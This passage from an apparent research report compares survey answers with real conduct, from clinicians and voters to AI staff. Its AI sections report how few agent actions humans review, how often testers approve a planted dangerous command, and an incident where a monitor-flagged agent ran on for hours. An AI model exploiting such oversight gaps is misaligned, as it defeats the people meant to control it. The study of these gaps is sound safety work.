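An Ethiopian study found a much smaller overall gap, but the average is misleading. Gage, Kruk and colleagues (2018), in *The know-do gap in sick child care in Ethiopia*, compared how 503 health workers handled a vignette about a feverish child with how they treated real children in front of an observer. On average they named 39 percent of the recommended steps in the vignette and carried out 34 percent in practice. The individual steps tell a different story:

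| Step | In the vignette | With real children |
|---|---|---|
| Test for malaria (real children with a fever) | 85% | 15% |
| Explain how to take the medicine | 58% | 7% |
| Take the child's temperature | 88% | 74% |
| Ask about diarrhoea | 36% | 68% |
| Ask about vaccinations | 11% | 42% |

The health workers overstated some steps and forgot to mention others they did routinely, so the errors partly cancelled out. About a third of them did better in practice than in the vignette. This undermines the common assumption that a vignette shows the best a clinician can do, and also the breakdown of the Chinese doctors above, which depends on that assumption.

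Knowledge hardly predicted practice. Health workers who scored 10 points higher on the vignette completed only about 1.5 percentage points more of the steps in practice. Doctors scored 51 percent on the vignettes and nurses 37 percent, but with real children they scored 33 and 34 percent. A ministry that used the vignettes to decide where to send its doctors would have wrongly expected them to provide better care than nurses.

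Some of the mismatch comes from the study's design. The survey had no identity numbers for health workers, so Gage and colleagues matched vignettes with observations by clinic, sex and type of job. The real children also had various illnesses, although limiting the comparison to those with a fever made little difference.

### Swiss voters

The best evidence that scenarios can estimate effects accurately comes from Switzerland. Until 2003, some municipalities held referendums on whether individual immigrants should become citizens. Voters received a leaflet describing each applicant's age, sex, origin, education, language skills and integration, and then voted in secret. Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto compared the referendum results with a survey they ran in the same municipalities in 2014 (*Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, 2015). The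 survey covered 1,979 citizens, and the main analysis used those aged 30 or over who said they had voted in such referendums.

Each respondent judged invented applicants in one of several formats. Some saw one applicant at a time and others saw two together, described either in a paragraph or in a table like a curriculum vitae. In a "forced choice" version, respondents had to pick one of the two. Hainmueller and colleagues then compared 21 effects, such as that of coming from Turkey instead of the Netherlands, with the effects in the real votes:

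| Format | Average error | Largest error | Respondents who accepted everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two applicants, table | 2 points | 9 points | 56% |
| Two applicants, paragraph | 3 points | 15 points | 63% |
| One applicant, table | 5 points | 19 points | 70% |
| One applicant, paragraph | 4 points | 17 points | 72% |
| Two applicants, table, forced choice | 4 points | 21 points | – |
| Forced choice, students and university staff | 7 points | 28 points | – |

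An average error of 2 points is impressive, but it slightly overstates the method's accuracy. Most features barely affected the real votes, and a survey can match an effect of zero by finding nothing. Origin had the largest effect. Voters were 15 to 19 points more likely to reject applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia than similar applicants from the Netherlands. The best format reproduced this penalty almost exactly. The single paragraph missed this most important result, showing no significant penalty for any country, even though its average error was only 4 points.

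The single-paragraph format looked most like the real leaflet, which suggests that respondents' attention mattered more than resemblance to the leaflet. People who saw two applicants together spent about 60 percent longer on the task, and fewer of them accepted everyone. Anyone who accepts every applicant adds a zero to the estimated effect. For the engineer's form, a researcher could pair versions that differ only in the manager, which would hide the researcher's interest in auditors from respondents.

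The survey did much worse at predicting the overall rejection rate. The best format predicted that voters would reject 21 percent of applicants, but they rejected 37 percent. No format that let people accept or reject everyone came closer. A forecast of how many immigrants would become citizens, based on the survey, would have been far too high.

### A misdirected email and a land dispute

Petzold and Wolbring came close to meeting their own requirement that the people, setting and varied features be the same in both halves of a comparison. They randomly divided 280 students at the University of Mannheim into two groups. One group received a misdirected email telling someone else that they had won a scholarship and had a month to accept it. The other group saw a picture of the same email and rated, from 0 to 10, how likely they would be to tell the sender about the mistake.

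Of those who received the email, 37.9 percent replied. In the survey, 66.5 percent of answers were "very likely", the top of the scale. Taken as a predicted reply rate, that share is about 29 points too high. If we instead read the average rating of 8.94 as an 89 percent chance of replying, the prediction is 51 points too high.

A monthly scholarship of €897 raised the reply rate to the real email by about 20 percentage points compared with a €100 book grant. In the survey, it raised the average rating by 0.3 on the ten-point scale, or 3 percentage points if we read the ratings as chances. But the true field effect could be anything from 3 to 38 points, so the data can't show much more than that the survey and field effects went in the same direction. Whether the intended recipient had a German or an Arabic name made no significant difference in the survey or the field, but the field estimate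 had a margin of error of about 18 points, so it could have missed substantial discrimination.

For *Validating Vignette Designs with Real-world Data*, Whiting and Ma (2020) surveyed 1,897 rural residents of three Chinese provinces about disputes over land rights. People responding to an invented dispute were more likely to say they would take legal action than people who had been through a real dispute were to report having taken it. The gap was largest for demanding steps such as petitioning the government or going to court. Estimates of how political connections and legal knowledge influence the decision also differed significantly between the invented and real disputes.

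This is weaker evidence than the email study, because the benchmark is what people remembered and chose to report. People who get into land disputes may also differ from their neighbours, and nobody can assign political connections at random. Some of the disagreement about effects may therefore come from the benchmark.

### The dispute over hiring

Forster and Neugebauer wanted a fairer test than earlier hiring studies, which often surveyed people other than those making the real decisions. In 2022 they sent 3,002 fictitious applications to German employers advertising apprenticeships, varying, among other details, whether the applicant had a German or a Turkish name. Eight weeks later they emailed the same employers a survey with eight similar applicants, each with a short cover letter, a CV and a school certificate, and asked whom they would invite to the next stage. The survey was completed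 by 480 employers (16 percent).

| | Real applications | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants invited | 54% | 59% |
| Effect of a Turkish name | −7 points | About 0 |
| Effect of having started and left higher education | +3 points (not significant) | −5 points |

Here the survey got the level nearly right but the effects wrong, the opposite of the Swiss result. The survey included some applicants with a lower school certificate, a group missing from the real applications. Without them, the survey figure would be about 61 percent, which is still fairly close. Some of this agreement may be luck, since employers in the survey compared eight invented people, while in the real applications the fictitious applicant competed with whoever else had applied.

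Social desirability bias may explain why the survey did not show the penalty for Turkish names, since German law forbids ethnic discrimination in hiring, but the answers were no more accurate among employers who scored low on a test of the tendency to flatter themselves, or among those who took longer over the survey. The bias is also an unlikely explanation for the higher education result. The survey showed a penalty for leaving university that the real applications did not, and employers have no obvious reason to hide their opinion of people who leave.

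Pickett objected that the two experiments were too different to compare. The survey varied applicants' grades and family background, which were fixed in the real applications, and used different names and photographs. Only 310 of the 3,840 survey profiles matched the real applications in grades, background and education. The real applications also contained details that the survey left out, such as why the applicant wanted to move. By the time of the survey, many employers had already invited a similar applicant and received a refusal or no answer.

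In their reply, Forster and Neugebauer argued that some of these differences were unavoidable. Identical applicants would have made employers suspicious, and a real application needs a postal address and a plausible reason for moving. Real applicants also differ in grades, so fixing the grades in the survey would not have reproduced the competition the fictitious applicants faced. When they adjusted the survey results for the particular names and photographs, the effect of a Turkish name stayed at about zero.

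The reply deals well with the names and photographs, but there are too few data to settle the other points. Forster and Neugebauer repeated the analysis with only the first profile each employer saw, and then with only the real applications sent to the 480 employers who answered the survey. The survey results matched the real decisions no better in either check. With 480 decisions, however, the margin of error on the effect of a name is about 9 points, so neither check can reliably distinguish a 7-point penalty from none. The 310 matching profiles would give a margin of about 11 points. The employers who answered the survey may still have been the ones who discriminated less.

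Pickett's objection about anonymity is his most important one for research on oversight. Forster and Neugebauer could link each survey answer to an employer, so the survey measured discrimination under stronger oversight than the field experiment did. No survey can hide that it is a study, but they could have promised half the employers anonymity and checked whether a penalty for Turkish names appeared in that half.

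The study is good evidence that a carefully made survey of real decision-makers can miss an effect that matters. It does not establish the broader claim that factorial surveys are unsuited to studying hiring, though two earlier studies lend that claim some support. According to Forster and Neugebauer, Pager and Quillian (2005) found that employers who sounded open to hiring former offenders on the telephone did not act accordingly, and Wulff and Villadsen (2020) found ethnic discrimination in real applications but not in an online survey. Both studies have weaknesses. In Pager and Quillian, the telephone survey asked about hiring while the field experiment recorded callbacks, and in Wulff and Villadsen, the online survey drew its respondents from a panel.

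### When someone is watching the benchmark

Real conduct also depends on who is watching. Hospitals often check hand hygiene by sending an auditor to a ward to count how often staff clean their hands. Staff who notice the auditor tend to clean them more often, so the count may not reflect what they do when no auditor is there.

Suppose nurses clean their hands on 40 percent of the required occasions when they are alone and on 70 percent when an auditor is in view, but report 75 percent in a survey (all invented numbers). A researcher who checks the survey against the audit will conclude that the nurses' answers are 5 points too high, while one who uses a hidden counter on the soap dispensers will find a gap of 35 points. If the survey asked about an ordinary shift, only the hidden counter provides a fair comparison.

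The same problem affects the medical studies. The Ethiopian health workers had an observer in the room for about three visits each, and Gage and colleagues note that clinicians elsewhere performed worse after about seven observations, presumably because they got used to being watched. The 34 percent recorded in Ethiopia may therefore be too high, and the real gap between vignettes and everyday practice may be larger than 6 points. Undercover patients largely avoid this problem, although the Chinese doctors had agreed to receive one "at some point in the next six months". If agreeing to this made them more careful with all their patients, their ordinary care was even worse than it appeared in the study.

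The real forms used as a benchmark must therefore have been filled in under the same oversight that the scenario describes. To test answers about a form that nobody checks, the researcher has to compare real forms with the test logs afterwards, and the engineers must not have expected this when they filled in the forms. Forms from the week of an announced audit would be the right benchmark only for the version of the scenario with an announced audit. If the researcher used them for both versions, the auditor would appear to have no effect on actual conduct.

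### What separates good matches from bad ones

| Study | Level in the scenarios | Effects in the scenarios | Who could see the real conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findley and colleagues | Poor match | Poor match | An apparent customer |
| Sylvia and colleagues | 45 points too high | Not tested | An apparent patient |
| Gage and colleagues | 6 points too high on average | Wrong about doctors and nurses | An observer in the room |
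| Hainmueller and colleagues | Rejections 16 points too low | Close in the best format | Nobody |
| Petzold and Wolbring | At least 29 points too high | Right direction | The sender of the email |
| Whiting and Ma | Too high, especially for costly steps | Poor match | Known only from respondents' reports |
| Forster and Neugebauer | 5 points too high | Missed or reversed | An apparent applicant |

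Petzold and Wolbring propose that scenarios work when there is no strong norm about the right answer, or when the norm is easy to follow in real life, and that they fail when good conduct is easy to claim but hard to carry out. The land disputes fit this proposal, since the answers were least accurate for going to court and petitioning the government. *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment* also argues that intentions should match behaviour better when the personal risk is low. However, replying to a misdirected email takes almost no effort, and the scenario answers were still badly wrong about the overall level of replies. Scenarios about easy actions may therefore be more accurate about effects than about levels.

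The part about norms is less certain. Petzold and Wolbring count the Swiss votes among the choices with few norms, but Hainmueller and colleagues considered them a hard test because the Swiss constitution forbids discrimination by origin and respondents might have wanted to hide that they discriminated. Researchers can easily decide that a topic was not sensitive once the survey proves accurate. Forster and Neugebauer predicted in advance that their survey would do better on education than on ethnicity, but it did badly on both.

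A result from rural China supports a milder form of the idea. Sylvia and colleagues asked 2,022 heads of household where they would go first if a family member had a cough and fever for two weeks. Of those who would see a doctor, 46 percent chose the village clinic, 31 percent the township health centre and 23 percent a larger hospital. Households that had recently had such an illness reported making similar choices. The decision was familiar, and respondents had no reason to be ashamed of any answer.

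The choice of respondents mattered a great deal in Switzerland. When Hainmueller and colleagues gave the forced-choice format to students and university staff, the penalty for Turkish and Yugoslav applicants disappeared and the average error nearly doubled. But the results for the Chinese doctors and the German employers show that surveying the right people isn't enough.

A scenario also works better if it can contain everything that influences the real decision. The survey could repeat the short list of facts that the Swiss leaflets gave voters. The medical vignettes left out the income from drug sales, and no survey could reproduce all the applications an employer actually receives. The engineer's form is somewhere in between, because a page can hold the tests and the deadline but not a history of favours owed to the manager.

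Laboratory experiments offer some wider support for trusting measured effects more than measured levels. In *Assessing the Correspondence between Experimental Results Obtained in the Lab and Field*, Coppock and Green (2015) reviewed 12 studies that tested similar treatments in the laboratory and in the field. They found a rank correlation of 0.73, so treatments with larger effects in the laboratory tended to have larger effects in the field. They caution that researchers choose which comparisons to make and publish. A rank correlation also doesn't measure whether the laboratory effects matched the field effects in size, and people in a laboratory usually make actual choices instead of predicting what they would choose.

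By these standards, a scenario about signing a false safety form is a difficult case. Honesty is a strong norm, and refusing to sign could delay a release and anger a manager, so engineers' answers will probably make them look better than they are. It is less clear how well those answers would predict the effect of an auditor, because the Swiss, Mannheim and German hiring studies varied the applicants or the size of a scholarship, and none varied who was watching.

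## What AI developers and operators do when their conduct can be seen

Research on AI work shows how some developers and operators handled a task, and one study shows how developers' work changed when somebody checked it. Unlike the matched studies of doctors, voters and employers, this research seldom records what people expected to do.

### Developers with a policy to follow

Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, asked 194 graduate students to explain an AI system to the people who would use it. The system was a fictional low-cost device that checks eye images for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. Each student received a working model and an assignment of about eight hours, which was to write a general guide to the device and an explanation of one patient's result. Most students on the course had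 experience in software or data science, and 29 percent had worked in industry.

In the first semester, 124 students were randomly given one of six versions of a written policy as guidance. Some versions were short and some detailed, and their stated purposes differed. Students assessed their own compliance, which did not affect their grade, and complied about equally with all six versions. In the second semester, 70 students received the detailed policy, and graders marked them on whether they had followed it.

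Enforcement raised compliance with almost every requirement the researchers scored, but only 20 percent of the second group stated which personal data the device used, and 47 percent explained how to report misuse or harm. The explanations of a patient's result hardly became easier to understand. In the first semester, the researchers judged that 88 percent of them required knowledge of machine learning, and in the second, 86 percent. One student had printed the numerical scores for the top row of pixels. Enforcement did lead more students to consider how people would use the device, perhaps because writing about harms and reporting required it.

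The students improved most on what a grader could easily check, such as whether a page mentioned the device's limitations. It takes more effort to judge whether a patient would understand those limitations.

Students were not randomly assigned to the two groups, so the effect of enforcement is less certain. The groups took the course in different semesters, and only the second was told whom to write for. Nahar and colleagues note that compliance did not rise for the requirement to name the organisation responsible for the system, which they had dropped from the second policy. This is some evidence that the second group was not simply more diligent, although even diligent students had little reason to add something they had not been asked for.

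Students in the first group often claimed to have followed the policy when they plainly had not, although many admitted they didn't know how to write simply enough. Their grade did not depend on compliance, so some had probably misunderstood the policy rather than lied. Surveys can be wrong for the same reason, and making them anonymous would not correct this kind of mistake.

### Professionals who oversee AI advice

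Operators can also undermine a rule without meaning to. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) tested whether human overseers prevent an AI system from discriminating. They had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each choose between two applicants twelve times.

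The applicants were real people who had taken part in an earlier experiment. They had added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a small loan to repay. Recruiters earned more if they picked someone who had solved many sums, and bankers earned more if they picked someone who had repaid a lot. The researchers assigned the professionals to one of three conditions:

- 460 chose without AI.
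- 474 saw advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality.
- 477 saw advice from a "generic" AI that used both, and favoured men and Germans.

The researchers told the third group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate. Yet the professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. They followed neither closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, although most would have earned more by always taking the advice.

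The AI's weak influence was enough to change who got chosen. Professionals working without AI favoured women. That preference disappeared among those using the fair AI, and those using the generic AI discriminated against women. An overseer can therefore reject much of an AI's advice and still pass on its bias.

The experiment varied the AI but not the oversight of the professionals. Nobody reviewed their choices, and no employer would see them. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule an AI. Professionals might therefore act differently if their bank reviewed every override, and whether they acted better or worse would depend on what the bank wanted.

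### Feeling careful and being careful

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured three kinds of oversight of an AI's work in *Looks Fine to Me*. *Perceived oversight* is how carefully and successfully people think they evaluated the work. *Behavioural oversight* is what they visibly do to evaluate it, such as reading the code or running extra tests. *Effective oversight* is whether they find and fix the fault in the work. Someone who reports checking an AI's work carefully may be describing any of the three.

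Thirty-six people who could program in Python each completed six tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a fault that made an automatic check fail in two others, and had a fault that passed the check in the remaining two. The instructions included a warning that the check covered only basic functions, so participants had a reason to look further.

| Kind of oversight | Measure | Result for the silent faults |
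|---|---|---|
| Perceived | Confidence in the finished code, from 1 to 5 | 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where the fault remained |
| Behavioural | Time spent on the task, among other measures | 10.8 minutes on average when people fixed the fault, 5.8 when they didn't |
| Effective | Whether the participant fixed the fault | Fixed in 28 of 71 tasks (39 percent) |

People were almost as confident when they missed the fault as when they fixed it. Asking them in a survey "Are you confident that your code met the requirements?" would have been a poor way to find out whether it did.

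Ratings of thoroughness were more useful, but only for comparing tasks done by the same person. Sixteen participants fixed one silent fault and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves almost one point more thorough on the one they fixed. Participants who rated themselves higher than others did not reliably spend more time or run more tests. Researchers who want to know when operators become careless may therefore learn more by asking each operator to compare two occasions than by asking each for a single rating.

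Typing activity was also a poor measure of careful work. People who fixed a silent fault spent 62 percent of the task not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking, while people who missed it spent 43 percent. A company that monitored developers by counting keystrokes could mistake the more careful ones for idle.

After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed. They then fixed 51 percent of silent faults, up from 28 percent. They may have become more careful because they now expected someone to check their results, but they had also had practice and could guess that more faults were coming. The study had no group without the feedback, so it can't separate these explanations.

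A visible failure seemed to make participants more alert, though perhaps not for long. They fixed a silent fault in 12 of 24 tasks when it came immediately after a failed check, but in only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from six people, so the difference is suggestive at best. If it holds, one embarrassing audit may not keep staff careful for months.

The participants wore eye-tracking glasses, so they could hardly forget they were being studied. They also met a fault in four of six tasks, far more often than most developers would expect. People might catch fewer faults in everyday work, without the glasses and after a long run of correct code, though developers who know their own code well might catch more. The share of silent faults fixed ranged from 17 percent among beginners to 57 percent among advanced programmers, but those groups had only six and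 seven people.

### Approving a coding agent's commands

Records from software in daily use avoid the artificial setting, but they rarely show which decisions were mistakes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of the coding agent's requests for permission to run individual actions, but rejected 39 percent of the plans it proposed. Anthropic published these figures to argue for replacing most of the requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people approve actions carelessly.

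The 97 percent figure alone does not show carelessness. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, someone who read every request and rejected only the dangerous ones would approve 99.9 percent. Real users rejected far more, presumably for other reasons, and the approval rate can't show whether they caught the dangerous ones. The figure for plans is hard to compare, because people may reject a safe plan that isn't what they wanted, but it does suggest that users are willing to refuse the agent when they have their own view.

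The approval rate also leaves out decisions that users no longer make. About half of active command-line users had written a rule that let the agent run certain commands without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests turned off. The 97 percent figure may therefore be based on few requests to the people least inclined to read them.

Anthropic also paid for a planted-fault test, which, unlike the approval rate, can measure how often people catch a dangerous request. A research vendor recruited 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it caused no harm, because only the text had changed.

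Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) stopped the command, with a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. The share who stopped it fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent among testers who had seen 50 or more requests. Fatigue or habit could explain the fall, but people who approve everything without reading also get through requests faster, so more of them may have reached the fiftieth request. If so, some of the fall came from this change in who was being tested, and the rest from a loss of vigilance.

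The testers were not working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a file had been deleted. Developers protecting their own code might read more carefully. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful than someone working alone. The 13.6 percent figure is therefore a useful warning about this kind of approval, but the figure for developers at work could be higher or lower.

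In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) found no published test that planted faults to see whether the specialists who review agents inside AI companies would catch them, although companies have tested the automated monitors that select cases for those reviewers. Other fields use such tests. The US Transportation Security Administration, for example, projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' X-ray feeds. Pistillo and colleagues, who work at the safety company Apollo Research, warn that these tests probably overstate how often people catch real problems, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test.

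According to Pistillo and colleagues, staff at leading AI companies review less than 0.01 percent of what the companies' own agents do. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. Giving a reviewer a record with a planted fault would test the reviewer's judgement, but it would not measure the much larger chance that no person would ever see the fault.

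Reviewers also have to act on what they see. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, an automated monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. The incident shows why a study of operators should record both when they noticed the problem and when they stopped the agent, though one incident can't establish how quickly staff usually respond.

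### Employers with a legal duty to publish audits

New York City's Local Law 144 prohibits employers from using certain automated tools in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested them for race and gender bias within the past year. Employers must notify applicants and post the audit results, which creates a public record. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law in July 2023.

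In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13. The roughly 95 percent of employers where they found no audit report did not necessarily break the law, because an employer that doesn't use a tool covered by the law has nothing to post, and outsiders can't see who uses one. The paper calls this problem "null compliance".

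The public record describes real conduct, but it can't show how many of the 391 employers used a covered tool, and the compliance rate depends almost entirely on that number. If 20 did, the 18 audit reports would mean that 90 percent of them complied with the duty to post one. If 300 did, the figure would be 6 percent. A scenario study would avoid this problem because the researcher can state that the employer uses a covered tool.

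In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city agency had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies, as RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports. A researcher who had used the agency's findings as the benchmark for employers' conduct would have been measuring the quality of the inspections rather than their conduct.

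The Comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says that the agency had particular trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. An employer could reduce its chance of being caught by publishing nothing. Complaints were unlikely to reveal these violations, since applicants often didn't know that a tool had screened them. Those who did know might not have reached the right office. According to Christa N'dure, 75 percent of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline were misrouted.

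These findings are better evidence of the oversight employers faced than of how they responded to it. Some employers may have ignored the law because they expected no one to check, while others may have misunderstood whether it covered them. Nobody randomly assigned employers to stronger or weaker enforcement, so the record can't show how many would have complied if they had expected a competent inspection.

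Enforcement may now be changing. The agency agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. By November 2026 it had a larger budget, more staff and a new division for data analysis. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advised companies to expect tougher enforcement. Researchers could search the same 391 employers again to see whether more had posted audits. An increase would be encouraging but ambiguous, because more employers may also have started using the tools.

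### Staff who resigned or spoke out

The most visible conduct of AI developers is the hardest to express as a rate. Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that in October he told the New York City Council that the industry's approach was "extremely reckless", and that the former Google DeepMind researcher Alex Turner also testified about the dangers of AI.

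AIWI examined more than 70 whistleblowing cases related to AI safety and published 22 of them, six named and sixteen anonymous. No public record shows how many insiders had a comparable concern, and many of those who kept quiet may never tell anyone. The 22 cases would represent 11 percent of 200 such insiders, but about 1 percent of 2,000.

One of AIWI's cases includes, unusually, a rough count of others who faced a similar choice. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI, although this put at risk about $2 million in equity, or 85 percent of his family's net worth. According to an online post that AIWI cites, similar agreements had already bound more than 500 former employees. This suggests that refusing was rare, but others may have refused without announcing it, and some who signed may have had no criticism to make.

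How researchers choose cases can determine what a collection seems to show. In the 30 cases that Beri and Baker drew at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers, 13 percent sought anonymity. In AIWI's collection, 16 of 22 cases (73 percent) were anonymous. This difference doesn't show that AI staff are five times as likely to hide their names, because AIWI deliberately looked for anonymous reports in the press, and Beri and Baker suspect that a case is more likely to become famous when the public knows who the whistleblower is.

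Beri and Baker also tried to learn about colleagues who knew of the wrongdoing and did not report it. They found so little reliable information that they left it out of the published data. Without data on those colleagues, a factor common among whistleblowers can't be called a cause of whistleblowing. At least 87 percent of the whistleblowers in the sample seemed to have moral motives, for example, but the same could be true of people who stayed silent.

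The known cases are more useful for showing what can happen to someone who speaks up. Between 57 and 67 percent of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied suffered retaliation. Lukasz Krupski, who raised safety concerns at Tesla, won two legal cases and about £10,000 in compensation but was still unemployed when AIWI published his story. An engineer deciding whether to report a false form may have such stories in mind even if the scenario promises legal protection.

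The anonymous reports also include insiders' claims from April 2025 that OpenAI had cut safety evaluations for its main models from months to days and had tested earlier versions of models instead of the ones it released. AIWI did not ask the companies to corroborate the cases, but the second claim suggests a useful variant of the engineer's scenario, where the engineer has tested last month's model instead of the one being released. The engineer might then sign the form without feeling dishonest, and an auditor who compared the form with the test logs might find nothing missing.

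Counts by company are also poor measures of misconduct. OpenAI accounts for six of the sixteen anonymous cases and xAI for five, but a company can appear often because it behaves worse, has more staff, attracts more reporters or employs people who are more willing to talk. According to another of the anonymous reports, OpenAI's security team used a custom version of ChatGPT, with access to internal messages and documents, to work out which employees could have leaked information. If such searches scare employees out of talking, a company that searches harder for leakers could appear in fewer cases even if its conduct had not improved.

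### Forecasts and conduct in the same people

Several of these studies compared what people said with what they did, but none asked AI staff to predict their own conduct and then observed the same people. If such a study exists, it is not well known. A company that tested its own reviewers this way might prefer not to publish the result.

Gaudeul and colleagues came fairly close to comparing operators' predictions about their own conduct with their actual choices. They asked professionals which types of applicants they preferred and how much each characteristic mattered to them, before the professionals chose any applicants. Those who expressed a preference for a gender or nationality tended to choose accordingly, with or without an AI. But these preferences weren't predictions about particular choices, and the researchers did not ask the professionals how often they would overrule a discriminatory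 AI.

The closest comparison for future developers is *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States. The survey asked which companies they had applied to, and then how concerned they would be if their work served purposes such as military use or invasion of privacy. When the answers seemed to conflict, it showed respondents examples of the company's conduct and asked for their thoughts.

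Many respondents had applied to companies linked to practices that worried them, and some had not known about the link. Depending on the issue, 50 to 83 percent had some awareness of the examples. After seeing them, only 55 percent of respondents with such a conflict said they were less likely to apply to the company. Others cited the salary, the poor job market or the difficulty of finding an employer without similar problems.

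The respondents' applications matched their priorities better than their concerns. On average, they ranked pay first among their considerations and ethical concerns last among the named factors. Asking what people would give up may therefore be more informative than asking what worries them. The comparison is limited because students reported their own applications, so the researchers did not observe any conduct, and because students described their concerns after applying.

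A planted-fault test would allow a better comparison with little extra work. Some weeks before the coding study, the vendor could have shown a random half of the 1,053 testers several permission requests, one of them dangerous, and asked which they would approve. Comparing the two halves during the study would show whether being asked had made people more alert. The answers would also show whether the testers who later approved the dangerous command had expected to stop it or already knew that they rarely read what they approve.

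## Checking, correcting and reporting an estimate

Suppose 70 percent of a company's safety staff say in a survey that they would refuse to sign the form for the two missing tests. The researcher has no study comparing AI staff's answers with what the same people later did, but can still work out what the figure would mean if every answer were honest, and can correct it after observing what some of the staff actually do.

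### What honest answers leave open

People can answer a survey honestly, know themselves well and still act differently from what they said. In *The Use of Intentions Data to Predict Behavior*, a 1989 working paper published in a journal in 1990, Manski calculated how large this difference can get. He assumed a best case in which respondents know their own chance of acting in a certain way, and answer "yes" if it is above one half and "no" if it is below. An engineer with a 51 percent chance of refusing and one with a 99 percent chance would both say they would refuse.

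In this best case, between 50 and 100 percent of the people who say yes will act, and between 0 and 50 percent of those who say no. If s is the share who say yes, the share of everyone who acts lies between

lowest: ½ × s + 0 × (1 − s) = s/2

highest: 1 × s + ½ × (1 − s) = s/2 + ½

With s = 0.7, the actual refusal rate could be anywhere from 35 to 85 percent. The range is always 50 points wide. Surveying more people doesn't narrow it, because a yes-or-no question doesn't record each person's chance of refusing.

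The range for an effect is twice as wide as the range for a single rate. If 70 percent say they would refuse when nobody checks and 85 percent say so with an auditor, the bounds on the actual refusal rates are 35 to 85 percent and 42.5 to 92.5 percent. The auditor could then lower the rate by up to 42.5 points or raise it by up to 57.5. Without further assumptions, even perfectly honest yes-or-no answers can't show whether the auditor raises or lowers the rate.

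Manski pointed out that asking for a probability solves this problem in the best case, which is another reason to use a scale from 0 to 100. Offering a few categories such as "unlikely", "possible" and "likely" does not fully solve it, and *Comparing Predictions and Outcomes* derives similar bounds for such questions.

Real answers don't always fit the best case. Manski used a survey that asked young Americans in autumn 1973 what they expected to be doing a year later. Among the men, 80 percent of those who expected to be working were, and so were 42 percent of those who did not expect to be. Both figures fit the bounds. But only 16 percent of the men who expected to take vocational courses were taking one, far below the minimum of 50 percent. Such a result usually means that people misjudged or misreported their chances. It can also happen when one event changes everybody's conduct, such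 as a scandal at a rival company that makes all the engineers more careful the week after the survey.

The bounds apply most directly to a question such as "Do you expect to sign an incomplete form at the next launch?", where events before the launch could change the outcome. "Would you sign today?" is a question about a decision based on the facts in the text. The uncertainty in the answer comes from what the text leaves out, such as the manager's tone of voice, so the bounds are only a rough guide.

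### Correcting the answers

To do better than the bounds, the researcher has to find out how often people who give each answer really act. The formula is

P(act) = P(act | says yes) × s + P(act | says no) × (1 − s)

where the vertical bar means "among those who". Here "act" means refusing to sign, and "says yes" means saying that one would refuse.

Take an invented example. A company lets researchers survey 60 of its safety staff and later see what each of them does with a form for an unfinished test. Forty-eight say they would refuse, and 24 of them do (50 percent). The other 12 say they would sign, but 2 of them refuse (17 percent). Actual refusal is therefore

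0.50 × 0.80 + 0.17 × 0.20 = 0.43

which is 26 people out of 60, although 80 percent said they would refuse.

The researchers then survey 200 other staff without observing what they do, and 70 percent say they would refuse. Applying the same two rates gives

0.50 × 0.70 + 0.17 × 0.30 = 0.40

so the corrected estimate is 40 percent. Its uncertainty has three parts, one for each of the two rates and one for the new survey. If a is the first rate and b the second, then

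variance = s² × a(1 − a)/48 + (1 − s)² × b(1 − b)/12 + (a − b)² × s(1 − s)/200

= 0.0026 + 0.0010 + 0.0001 = 0.0037

This gives a margin of error of about 12 points, or a range from 28 to 52 percent. Nearly all of that error comes from having observed the conduct of only 60 staff. Surveying 2,000 new people instead of 200 would leave the margin at about 12 points. Reducing it to 5 points would require observing about 400 staff. The calculation is rough because the second rate comes from only 12 people and could plausibly be anything from 2 to 48 percent.

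Even this margin is probably too narrow, because another team might have worded the scenario differently and got an answer well outside the range. *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments* (List, 2026) cites research covering 86 meta-scientific studies, in which allowing for differences in study design and analysis roughly doubled the usual margins of error.

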